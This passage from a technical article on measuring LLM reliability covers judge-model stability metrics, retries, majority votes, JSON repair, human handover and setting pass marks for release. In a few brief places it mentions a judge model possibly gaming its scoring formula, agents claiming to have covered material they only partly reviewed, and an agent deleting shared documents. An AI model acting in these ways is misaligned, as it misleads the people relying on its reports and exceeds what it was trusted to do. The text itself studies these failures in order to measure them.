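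Llama's PICO score equals those of GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.6, which are larger models, but only Llama had trained on thousands of pairs from the same program that made the test pairs. It may have learned what the scoring formula rewards, such as very short phrases, without becoming a better judge of medical text. A test on pairs ranked by doctors would help show whether its judgment had improved.

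De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps only after fine-tuning has given the model some grounding in the subject. Their results fit that conclusion, but they report only one model per training method, and the reinforcement-only model had an odd result. Its ρ on MedQA rose from 0.4% to 3.8%, even though an unreadable verdict never earned a reward and a readable guess would have earned one half the time. A fault in that training run could also explain the drop in correctness.

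In their summary, the researchers compare the two-stage model's ρ of 1.6% with the 3.6% of reinforcement learning alone, but they compare its v of 0.05 with the base model's 0.08. For each measure, they chose the Llama version with the worst figure as the comparison. Relative to the base model, ρ fell only from 2.3% to 1.6%.

They tested the differences in correctness with the McNemar test but gave no confidence intervals for v or ρ. A rough calculation from their tables, treating the models' results as independent, puts the fall in v at about three standard errors and the fall in ρ at about one. The improvement in robustness is therefore probably real, while the improvement in format compliance could easily be due to chance.

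### How the number of runs changes v

Suppose a judging model picks the right response in a pair with probability p, independently on each run. For that pair, the difference between pass@3 (right at least once in three runs) and pass^3 (right every time) is

1 − (1 − p)³ − p³ = 3p(1 − p)

The expected value of v is the average of 3p(1 − p) over all pairs. The base model had a v of 0.08, meaning it was right in some runs but not others on about 8% of pairs.

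With k runs, the expression becomes 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ − pᵏ, which rises with k unless p is exactly 0 or 1:

| Chance of being right on one run | v with 3 runs | v with 5 runs | v with 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

A team that ran its judging model ten times and compared the result with de Oliveira and colleagues' figures would wrongly conclude that its model was less stable. The chance that two runs disagree, 2p(1 − p), is better for comparison because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of runs. For three runs, this chance is v divided by 1.5, so two runs of the base model would disagree on about 5% of pairs, and two runs of the two-stage model on about 3%.

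*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 5,000 pairs of responses ten times each at temperature zero. On average, any two runs disagreed on 4.9% of the pairs, but 12.5% of the pairs received different verdicts across the ten runs. With only three runs, that share would have been about 7.4%.

Like other measures of agreement, v can be low when many verdicts are wrong. A judging model that answered "A" to everything would have a v of 0, a ρ of 0 and a correctness of about 0.5. A weaker preference for the first response would be harder to spot, because repeating a pair in the same order doesn't reveal it. Testers can check for it by presenting each pair in both orders and analysing the two orders separately. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) reports that an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority on the same pair, but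 the order changed at random between runs, so this figure mixes chance with any effect of order.

The average v also depends on how much weight each task gets. De Oliveira and colleagues weight the five tasks equally, so the 187 PICO pairs count as much as the 1,273 from MedQA. Weighting by the number of pairs gives a v of roughly 0.062 for the base model, 0.068 after fine-tuning only, 0.070 after reinforcement learning only and 0.042 after both. The two-stage model still comes first, but the base model moves from last place among the Llama versions to second.

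### How ρ can reverse a ranking

ρ divides the invalid responses by the number of errors, so it can rise simply because a model makes fewer mistakes. Multiplying ρ by the error rate, which is 1 minus correctness, gives the approximate share of all results that are invalid. On MedQA, o4-mini had a ρ of 12.8%, the highest in the study. But it made errors on only about 4% of pairs, so about 0.5% of its results were invalid. The base model's ρ on MedCalc was 5.5%, less than half as high, but it made errors on about 35% of pairs, so about 1.9% of its results were invalid. These are approximations, because the published figures are rounded.

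The problem also appears within a single task. The last two columns below are estimates for MedCalc. If the researchers counted pairs rather than single runs, only one whole number of invalid results fits each row's rounded figures.

| Llama on MedCalc | Correctness | v | ρ | Invalid results out of 839 | Invalid rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.65 | 0.07 | 5.5% | 16 | 1.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.71 | 0.05 | 6.5% | 16 | 1.9% |
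| Reinforcement learning only | 0.57 | 0.03 | 4.7% | 17 | 2.0% |
| Both stages | 0.75 | 0.02 | 4.2% | 9 | 1.1% |

The first three versions had almost the same number of invalid results. ρ rose after fine-tuning because the model gave fewer wrong verdicts, and fell after reinforcement learning because it gave more. Format clearly improved only in the last row.

The reinforcement-only model improved on the base model in both v and ρ, but its correctness fell from 0.65 to 0.57, not far above guessing. It became more consistent largely by repeating its mistakes, failing in all three runs on about 40% of pairs, compared with about 30% for the base model.

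Because ρ is calculated only from errors, there is little data to estimate it when a model is very accurate. The 12.8% for o4-mini probably represents 6 invalid results among 47 errors, which gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 25%. The invalid rate doesn't have this problem because it is calculated over the whole test.

The paper describes its average ρ as an unweighted mean of the five tasks, but the published averages match what one gets by pooling the errors from all five. Pooling gives o4-mini 2.2% and the base model 2.3%, whereas an unweighted mean would give about 3.5% and 1.4%. Over the whole test, o4-mini had roughly half as many invalid results as the base model.

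Format was a minor problem in this study, whichever average one prefers. About 98% of the base model's errors were readable verdicts for the wrong response. De Oliveira and colleagues also tried to train Qwen models with the same software, but left them out because many of the models' outputs broke the format. Readers therefore can't tell how common format failures would be with a different base model.

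### How repeatable other judging models are

Format failures can be far more common in other setups. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable. The verdict came last, and some responses hit the 4,096-token limit before reaching it. Ayyagari thinks the model had got stuck repeating itself, possibly because the study allowed it very little reasoning. Requiring a schema that put the explanation before the verdict almost eliminated the failures. In the full study, at least 99.8% of verdicts from each of four judging models were valid.

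The four models differed widely in stability. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, two runs disagreed on 0.13% of pairs for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari warns that the provider may have returned some stored verdicts instead of running the model again, which would make a model look more stable than it is. If this happened more often with Haiku, it could explain part of the gap.

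Stability also depends on what the model judges. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used o4-mini to score agents' actions as incomplete, made up or faithful to the information they had. Two runs at a temperature of 1 matched a run at zero on 85% and 82% of 160 samples. The same model's v in the medical study implies that two runs would agree on about 95% of pairs. Some of the difference may come from the change in temperature, and a choice among three scores leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between two responses.

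Newer models still change their verdicts between runs. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI agents on open scientific problems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each graded 52 research papers by AI agents four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time on 86.5% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 57.7%, although Claude rated individual criteria more consistently. A paper had to meet every relevant criterion to pass a stage, so one changed rating could change the grade, and Claude's changes more often affected criteria that decided the result. GPT-6 Astra's severe grading also made its overall grades more stable, since it never let a paper past the second stage and a paper that fails several criteria still fails if one rating changes.

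Verdicts are more repeatable when the categories are easy to tell apart. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether agents that had reviewed only part of the material they were given admitted the gap, failed to mention it or claimed to have covered everything. It judged each of the 774 cases eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of them. Most disagreements were between the last two categories, where an ambiguous sentence can fit either. Drawing one of the eight verdicts at random for each case changed the overall rates by less than one percentage point.

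Overall results were also more stable than single verdicts in Ayyagari's study, but not with every judging model. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same three models at the top of Arena-Hard in all ten runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

Changing the judging model can affect scores more than repeating the run. On MT-Bench, a test scored from 1 to 10, the same responses averaged 9.58 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 7.64 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Arena-Hard, only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude models ranked Qwen3-235B higher. Gemini may be biased toward its own writing, although the judges may also have differed in how they treated answers cut off by the length limit. A team that switches judging models partway through a project has to judge the earlier responses again before comparing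 scores.

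## Retries, votes and reformatting

In most applications, code around the model deals with bad responses before anything reaches a user. It may repeat a failed request, take a vote among several answers, fix broken JSON or pass the case to a person. These repairs affect the three measures differently:

| Repair | Correctness | Run-to-run robustness | Format compliance | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
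| Retry after an invalid response | More right answers overall | Better if failures are random | Better, except on inputs that always fail | One more call per failure, and a longer wait |
| Majority vote of three | Better on items the model usually gets right, worse on the others | Usually better | Better if two valid votes can outweigh an invalid one | Three calls, with little delay if they run at once |
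| Second call to reformat | Better if the format was hurting the answer, worse if the content changes | One more source of variation | Better | Two calls, one after the other |
| Lenient parser or JSON repair | Recovers right answers but can alter values | Better if the format varies between runs | Better | Almost none |
| Handing over to a person | Better among the answers the system still gives | Worse if the choice of cases varies | Better | A person's time |

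### Retrying invalid responses

Suppose 4% of a model's responses are invalid, and the software retries each failed request once. If every request has the same 4% chance of failing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of requests will still lack a valid response after the retry.

The same 4% could also arise because 2% of inputs always fail, perhaps because their answers are too long for the output limit, and the rest fail by chance. Each of the other 98% of inputs then has a failure probability of 0.02/0.98, and one retry leaves

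0.02 + 0.98 × (0.02/0.98)² = 2.04%

A second retry would cut the first figure to 0.006%, but the other would stay at about 2%.

A tester can tell the two cases apart by rerunning only the failed items. If about 40 items in a test of 1,000 fail the first time, one or two of them will fail again in the first case and about 20 in the second. The rerun should use the application's own retry code, because many applications add the error message to the prompt, which can help an input succeed when it would otherwise always fail. With greedy decoding on a repeatable server, retrying an unchanged prompt gives the same failure.

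At a 4% invalid rate, one retry adds only 4% more calls, but the affected users wait roughly twice as long. The retried items may also be harder than the rest. If 90% of valid first responses are right but only 60% of retried ones, retrying raises end-to-end success from 86.4% to about 88.8% by turning some failures into right answers, even though correctness among valid responses falls from 90% to 88.8%.

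In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested retries on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026. Each run had three steps, each with its own schema. The software retried a failed step up to three times, adding the error message to the prompt. Of 2,896 first attempts, 75.7% were valid. Retries repaired 679 of the 704 failures.

Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 24 of the 25 failures that remained. All 475 of its first attempts failed because it wrapped its JSON in code block markers. In those 24 cases, one field was also too long on every attempt. The first error messages mentioned only the broken JSON, so in 23 of them the model received just one message about the length before its last attempt. Verma suggests removing the markers before validation so that the message names the remaining error, but didn't test this.

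Haiku averaged 9.4 attempts per completed run, compared with 3.15 for Claude Opus 4.8; the minimum possible was three. Every retry included the error message, so the study can't show whether the message helped more than a plain retry would have. It also didn't measure whether the repaired responses were correct.

Retries are dangerous if the model can act before its response fails. An agent that issues a refund and then returns broken JSON may issue the refund again on the retry. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) recommend treating a model's output as a proposal until it passes a fixed check, and placing that check before any irreversible action.

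### What a majority vote does

If a model has a probability p of success on each run, and there is only one possible wrong answer, a vote among three independent runs is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each run is right with probability p = 0.6, a majority vote over three independent runs is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. For p = 0.4, the probability is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352. Voting therefore raises accuracy on items the model usually gets right and lowers it on items it usually gets wrong. If half the items have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.4, average accuracy stays at 50%.

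Both kinds of item become more repeatable. For Model B from the first section, which has p = 0.8 on every item, accuracy would rise from 80% to 89.6% and pass^3 from 51.2% to 71.9%. An item with p = 0.2 would become more repeatable by the same amount, but its success rate would fall to 10.4%.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting among 64 responses raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered its accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. The average rose because a few large gains outweighed many losses. A team that looked only at the average would miss those losses, which may matter if they fall on one group of customers.

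Voting can also help when p is below 0.5, provided the wrong answers differ from one another, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Suppose p is 0.4 and no two wrong answers match. Three votes then contain at least two right answers 35.2% of the time and exactly one right answer 43.2% of the time, which leaves a three-way tie. Picking one of the tied answers at random raises the success rate to 0.352 + 0.432/3 = 49.6%.

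### Ties and invalid votes

The rule for breaking ties has to be in place before the test. Bahuguna broke ties in alphabetical order, which made little difference to those results. But in an application that chooses between "approve" and "deny", the same rule would turn every tie into an approval.

Voting also needs a rule for invalid responses. If the software drops them, a single valid response out of three can decide the answer. A stricter rule requires two matching valid votes. With a 4% invalid rate and independent failures, at least two of three votes are invalid on 0.47% of requests, so the stricter rule leaves at least that share unanswered, compared with 0.006% when invalid votes are dropped.

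A vote of three can stop after two calls if the first two answers agree, because the third can't change the result. At p = 0.8 with one possible wrong answer, the software needs 2.32 calls on average, though requests that need the third call take longer. Larger votes bring diminishing returns. In *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026), 16 extra responses changed the winner on only 33 of the 201 questions where the original 16 votes had been closest.

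### Errors that votes share

Voting corrects occasional errors but not errors the model makes nearly every time. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses the design effect, the same formula that applies to grouped test items, to estimate how much correlated errors reduce the effective number of votes. If errors have a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to 8/(1 + 7 × 0.3) = 2.6 independent votes, and adding more votes can never raise that figure above 3.3.

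Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, tested voting on newer models in September 2026. The models read a contract and decided whether it supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. Votes among three responses brought only small, uncertain gains. Results from sending 30 such questions 12 times each show why:

| Model | Accuracy of single responses | Right all 12 times | Same wrong answer all 12 times | Answers varied |
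|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.3% | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 24 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.7% | 22 | 2 | 6 |

A vote can change the result only where answers vary. Gemini's answers did not vary, so a vote could not change its score. Sonnet's varied on one question, and getting that question right every time would add less than a point. Terra had more to gain, with six variable questions, but only 42% of its responses to them were right, so a vote could easily have lowered its score. Thirty questions are too few to rank the models, but these results give little reason to pay for three calls on this task.

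In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) reports slightly larger gains for older models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. A vote of five raised GPT-5 from 97.3% to 99.0%, correcting 18 answers and making none wrong. This removed nearly two thirds of the errors, though Ku considers the gain negligible. The low starting point may exaggerate the gain, since another single run of GPT-5 in the same study scored 98.8%. For a small model based on DeepSeek-R1, the vote corrected 98 answers but made 58 correct ones wrong.

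Reasoning may make a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. Because reasoning also left fewer wrong answers, voting still recovered about the same share of the remaining errors.

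Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Voting also doesn't always make results more repeatable in practice. Of the ten reasoning strategies that Potamitis and colleagues tested, voting varied the most between runs. It also cost nearly five times as much as a single chain of reasoning and scored lower. The lower score is consistent with the arithmetic of voting, since the model failed most of these tasks, but the greater variation is not. A team therefore can't assume that its voting system is stable without measuring it.

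### Reformatting a free answer

Using a second call to convert a free-form answer into the required format often improves accuracy, as Lee and colleagues found, but it can also change the answer. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses a repair prompt that tells the model to fix only the JSON and preserve the content character for character. This instruction is sensible, but software still has to check the result.

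A simple check is whether every value in the JSON also appears in the free answer. This catches invented names and numbers, but if the answer is "The customer asked for 400 dollars but is owed 40", it would miss a JSON field that gives 400 as the amount owed, because both amounts are in the text. A better method is to have the first call end with a line containing only the final answer, and compare that line with the JSON field.

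The second call should normally receive the free-form answer without the original question, so that it has less opportunity to solve the problem again. Testers who compare answers before and after conversion should count both those that become correct and those that become incorrect, because the two can cancel out in the average.

### Repairing broken JSON

Completing a broken value is much riskier than removing the markers around a block of code, which leaves the values inside unchanged. Suppose a customer is owed 400 dollars, and the response hits the length limit after `{"amount": 40`. A repair tool that adds the missing bracket turns this obvious failure into `{"amount": 40}`, which passes the schema check and underpays the customer by 360 dollars.

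Lists have the same problem, because a list that lost its last five entries looks complete once a tool adds the closing bracket. Paul, King and Shokri (2026), in *RepairFormer*, warn that existing repair tools for JSON and similar formats often delete material, which can lose content. Software should therefore check whether the response reached its length limit before repairing it, and retry with a higher limit if it did.

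Some projects limit what a repair may do. *templar* (2026), a system for radiology report templates, keeps only the complete structures already in the output, never adds a field or value, and checks the result against the schema. This avoids invented content, but it can drop the unfinished part of the output.

Other code changes values after the JSON has parsed. The evaluation software for *GutenOCR* (2026), a model that locates text in documents, repairs the JSON, renames fields and moves coordinates that fall outside the image to its edge. Renaming fields makes it easier to compare models that use different names, but moving coordinates replaces an impossible position with a plausible one. Pydantic, the validation library in Verma's study, converts types by default, so it would accept the string "40" as the number 40. This is harmless for an amount, but a product code such as "0040" would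 lose its leading zeros. Testers can find such changes by logging the text before and after each repair.

### Handing cases to a person

A system can also decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Coverage is the share of requests it answers itself, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. A stricter rule for answering lowers coverage and, if the rule is good at filtering out likely errors, also lowers the error rate.

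Suppose the system answers only when two runs agree and passes all other requests to a person. With one possible wrong answer per item, two runs of Model B agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Both are wrong 4% of the time, so the error rate among answered requests falls from 20% to 0.04/0.68 = 5.9%. If the person is wrong on 5% of the remaining 32%, the whole system is wrong on 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.05 = 5.6% of requests. Two runs of Model A always agree, so the system still answers every request and the error rate stays at 20%.

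Real models fall between the two. Zhang and colleagues sent one question about each of another 93 contracts 12 times, with some changes in how they presented the request. Here is what would have happened if the system had answered only when all 12 responses agreed:

| Model | Error rate of single responses | Coverage if all 12 must agree | Error rate among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.4% | 82.8% | 14.3% |
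| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.0% | 77.4% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.3% | 81.7% | 7.9% |

With Sonnet, passing on about a fifth of the cases would have roughly halved the error rate, but it would have taken 12 calls per request, and six unanimous answers would still have been wrong. On harder material, agreement can be a very weak sign of correctness. In Bahuguna's study, the majority answer in the group of questions with the highest agreement was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for a small Llama model.

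A model's own confidence also needs testing before use. Althoubi found that when an 8-billion-parameter model gave its answer a higher probability, the answer was more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. Confidence can also change from run to run. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automatic grading of students' work, found that 7.9% of GPT-5's confidence labels and 9.7% of GPT-5 mini's changed over five runs. If teachers use such labels to choose which work to review, some of their choices will depend on chance.

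### Testing the repaired system

Repairs interact, so adding up their separate benefits doesn't predict how the system will perform. For example, a lenient parser reduces the number of retries but may let an altered value into a vote. The team has to test the system as a whole, counting each complete pass, including all retries, votes and repairs, as one run. Estimating pass^3 takes at least three full passes, which means at least nine calls per item if each pass uses three votes.

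Fallbacks can also affect a score. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), which tested models in a game of hiding and seeking, kept a random move in the results after one model returned an incomplete response. The score therefore includes the fallback move as well as the moves the model chose.

To judge a single repair, the team can compare results with and without it on the same items. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) count rescues, which turn wrong answers into right ones, separately from regressions, which do the reverse. In one experiment, models wrote eight programs to check each majority answer to a mathematics problem. Replacing the majority answer when five programs agreed on a different one produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. Requiring six to agree produced 2.59 rescues and no regressions, which raised the net gain from 2.14 to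 2.59 per 100 cases.

Evaluations should also compare a repaired system with a better model used alone. When Ma and Zhang used a stronger model to correct a weaker model's votes, the combination scored lower than a simple vote among the stronger model's eight responses, even though the combination also used 16 responses from the weaker model.

First-attempt figures are still worth recording as a diagnostic. If a provider's update doubles the rate of invalid outputs from 4% to 8%, and failures are independent, the rate after one retry rises only from 0.16% to 0.64%. A team that watches only the final output could easily miss this change, but a team that also tracks first attempts would see that twice as many users are waiting for a second call.

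## Setting pass marks and deciding on release

A pass mark is the worst result a team will accept on one measure before it releases a system. Writing the pass marks down before the final test helps, because a team that has already seen its results may be tempted to accept 94% when it needed 95%. Commey suggests some starting values, such as at least 100 test examples for a new application, but tells teams to adjust them for the field's risks, traffic and the failures they see in use. The adjustment matters more than the starting value, since a failure rate that is harmless in one application can do serious damage in another.

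### Working back from the application

An invalid rate of 0.5% sounds low, but at 10,000 calls a day it means 50 failures. Suppose the software spots each invalid response from a refund model and passes the request to an employee, which takes 2 dollars of staff time. The 50 failures then cost 100 dollars a day. A valid response with the wrong amount goes through unnoticed and costs the company, say, 60 dollars, so two of these already do more damage than all 50 invalid responses. For each kind of failure, the pass mark follows from

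highest acceptable rate = acceptable daily loss / (calls per day × cost per failure)

If the company will accept a loss of 600 dollars a day from wrong amounts, it can tolerate a rate of 600 / (10,000 × 60) = 0.1%.

This mark can be looser if a person checks the output. If the reviewer catches 90% of the wrong amounts, the model can make ten times as many, so the mark rises from 0.1% to 1%. The company should measure the catch rate, for instance by adding known errors to the queue, because someone who has just seen 99 correct amounts may not look closely at the hundredth.

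Each step needs a higher pass mark when a job chains many steps together. If a job has 20 steps and each succeeds 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds 90.5% of the time (0.995²⁰). Finishing 99% of jobs would require each step to succeed 99.95% of the time, with one-tenth as many failures. In practice, failures may cluster in the difficult jobs, in which case more jobs finish. If each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, the share of jobs that finish must lie between 90% and 99.5%, so it is worth running some complete jobs to measure it.

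### How much testing a rare failure needs

A model can pass every trial in a test and still have a nonzero failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is close to 3/n. Commey saw no failures in 100 examples, so we can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 3%.

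Any failures in the test raise the bound:

| Failures in n trials | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 |

The team has to choose the number of trials and the number of failures it will allow in advance. If it keeps adding trials until the bound looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

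A system that only just meets the mark will usually fail such a test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A team that expects its system to be only slightly better than the mark should plan for a larger test that allows a few failures.

Repeating the same items gives less information than testing new ones. If the 3,000 trials are 300 items run ten times each, with the correlation of 0.744 between runs typical in the LeetCode study, they are equivalent to roughly 390 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.8%. Format failures may be more or less correlated than wrong answers, so the pilot should also estimate their correlation between runs.

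Testing is not a practical way to show that the worst failures are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues mention the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion through testing alone would take about three billion clean trials, or more than 800 years of traffic at 10,000 calls a day. A fixed limit in the surrounding code is a better protection. For example, if the software rejects any payout larger than the price of the order, testers don't have to prove how rarely the model requests one.

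### A choice among three models

Here are the results of three hypothetical models on the same items. Correctness refers to content only, so a right answer in a broken format counts as right. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Model | Mean correctness | Right on all three runs | Invalid rate | Wrong on all three runs | Batches of 20 with no invalid response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
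| P | 90% | 78% | 0.2% | 0–4% | 96% |
| Q | 87% | 85% | 0.1% | 9–12% | 98% |
| R | 92% | 84% | 3% | 0–4% | 54% |

Q was right on all three runs for 85% of the items. The other 15% add only 2 points to its average, so Q must have failed most of them on every run. P and R failed few items on every run, and most of their errors appear in some runs but not others.

Suppose an unattended pipeline imports the model's answers overnight in batches of 20 and rejects a whole batch if even one answer is unreadable. R would lose 46% of its batches, which rules it out despite its high correctness. On 10,000 requests that each arrive once, P would make about 300 fewer mistakes than Q. But if software can recognise the requests that Q persistently fails, the team can pass them to a person, and Q would be right on 96 to 99% of the rest. The same filter would raise P to 94% at most.

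Q is therefore the better choice if the filter works. If it doesn't, P makes fewer mistakes, but a system that gets one request in ten wrong probably shouldn't run unattended.

R is the best choice for **drafts that a person reviews**. The reviewer has 8 wrong drafts in 100 to correct, compared with 10 for P and 13 for Q, and can still read an answer that lacks a bracket. Variation between runs does little harm because the reviewer checks each draft separately.

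If R's invalid responses are random, a pipeline that retries them once cuts their rate from 3% to 0.09%, and the import program accepts 98% of batches. R is then right more often than Q and almost as repeatable, so it is the better choice unless the team has a good filter for Q's failures. But if R always fails on 1% of inputs, the import program still rejects 19% of batches after the retry, and P is safer. Rerunning R's failed items would show which case applies.

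All this assumes that the differences are real. If R and P have different outcomes on 15% of items, detecting R's 2-point lead in correctness takes about 2,900 items.

### Minimum marks or a weighted total

Some teams prefer to combine the measures into one score. With equal weights for mean correctness, success on all three runs and the share of valid responses, P scores 89.3, Q 90.6 and R 91.0. R comes first, although it would lose nearly half its batches in the unattended pipeline. R produces 30 times as many invalid responses as Q, but its share of valid responses is only 2.9 percentage points lower, which its lead in correctness more than offsets.

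Separate minimum marks prevent this kind of trade. If the unattended pipeline requires at least 80% on all three runs and at most 0.5% invalid responses, only Q passes. For reviewed drafts, a single minimum of 90% correctness leaves P and R, and the team can choose the better one.

Minimum marks also have a weakness, because a model at 79.9% fails a mark of 80% and one at 80.1% passes, though no test can distinguish the two. Where a bad release would have serious consequences, the lower end of the score's 95% confidence interval should be above the mark. With 500 independent items, a model then has to score a little over 83% to pass a mark of 80%.

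A weighted total is sound when the weights are costs in money, because savings on one kind of failure can pay for another. It is unsuitable when a failure causes harm that no saving would make acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score, but they leave safety out and treat any decline in it as violating a hard constraint. They argue that otherwise an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well.

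### Should the marks rise with autonomy?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more an agent does on its own, the more reliable it has to be. Inconsistent suggestions from a coding assistant are annoying but do no damage when a programmer reviews each one, and Rabanser and colleagues think this is why such assistants became popular despite their faults. But when a customer-service agent issues refunds itself, its output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works without human review.

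Researchers at Princeton University suggest that an organisation set minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a sandboxed pilot to real work, much as aircraft systems need certification before they enter service. They don't specify those levels. In their comment on NIST's draft guidance, they also ask evaluators to state whether a result is meant to support assisted or autonomous use.

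The harm done by the failures that get through is a better basis for a pass mark than autonomy. Autonomy matters because it changes how many failures get through, and the argument for using it seems right to that extent, since a reviewer who catches 90% of errors lets only 10% through. But autonomy is only a rough guide to harm. An unattended system that tags holiday photos can fail often without hurting anyone. A model that assists a doctor needs a high pass mark even though the doctor reads its output, because a plausible wrong dose is easy to miss.

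Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that separate reliability tests are redundant because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They agree that a model that is always right would be perfectly consistent, but say that current models are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests. When models are less than perfect, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

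Repeated runs reveal much more about a model with 90% mean success than about one with 99%. At 90%, pass^3 can be anywhere from 73% to 90%, while at 99% it must be between 97% and 99%. A team whose model is right 99% of the time on the team's own test items will therefore learn more from adding items than from adding runs, unless volume is so high that a difference of 2 points matters.

The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Software developers want the same result each time from a code-generating agent in an automated build, but a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is useless. An agent that always takes the same steps is easier to audit but may adapt badly when something goes wrong. Rabanser and colleagues reply that each team can weight their measures differently or leave some out. This is reasonable, but it means that nobody can set one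 consistency mark for all applications. It also helps to distinguish variety from failure. If a company wants ten different advertising slogans of at most 60 characters, the wording should vary, but every slogan should meet the limit.

### Failures that the marks don't cover

A model can pass tests of correctness, run-to-run robustness and format compliance and still do badly when customers phrase requests in their own way. Gupta changed the wording of 20 tasks, added irrelevant details and corrected some instructions midway. Success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% for agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model. The added details and corrections make this a harder test than rewording alone.

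Gupta also proposes looking for the point at which success drops below an acceptable level as repeats, rewording and tool faults increase. This suggests a more useful kind of pass mark. A team could require 90% success when one tool call in ten fails and customers use their own words, rather than under ideal conditions.

The three measures also count every wrong answer equally. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, and the other has permanently deleted shared documents. To separate such agents, they give each broken rule a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity.

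Even this formula can hide severe violations. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and one that does severe harm in 1% of tasks also scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. A release decision therefore needs a separate limit on severe violations. In the customer-service tests, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, so developers of a refund application could start by listing the amounts it must never get wrong.

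Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, matters if the system uses confidence to decide what a person should see. In another example from the same researchers, a team lets a coding agent block changes automatically when it is more than 85% confident of a bug, then finds that the agent is right only 55% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. The rule has blocked dozens of sound changes. Even a perfectly calibrated agent may not help reviewers choose which cases to check, because an agent that is right 70% of the time can achieve perfect calibration by reporting 70% confidence in every case. Recent models in the Princeton study were noticeably better calibrated, but on the GAIA tasks they had not improved at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

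None of these tests includes deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. A refund agent may be accurate and repeatable with honest customers and still pay a dishonest one who claims to be the manager. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their study, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves them out of its guide to automated evaluations, so a team has to plan that testing separately. Levinson and Feldman add that problems with cost, speed, privacy or tracing claims to their sources can make a capable model unfit for use.

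### The same model from different providers

A release decision applies to the system the team tested, and that includes the company that runs the model. Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so other companies can run it and sell access. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sent 4,000 requests to each of a number of providers and checked the tool calls that came back. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025 for the September 2025 version of the model:

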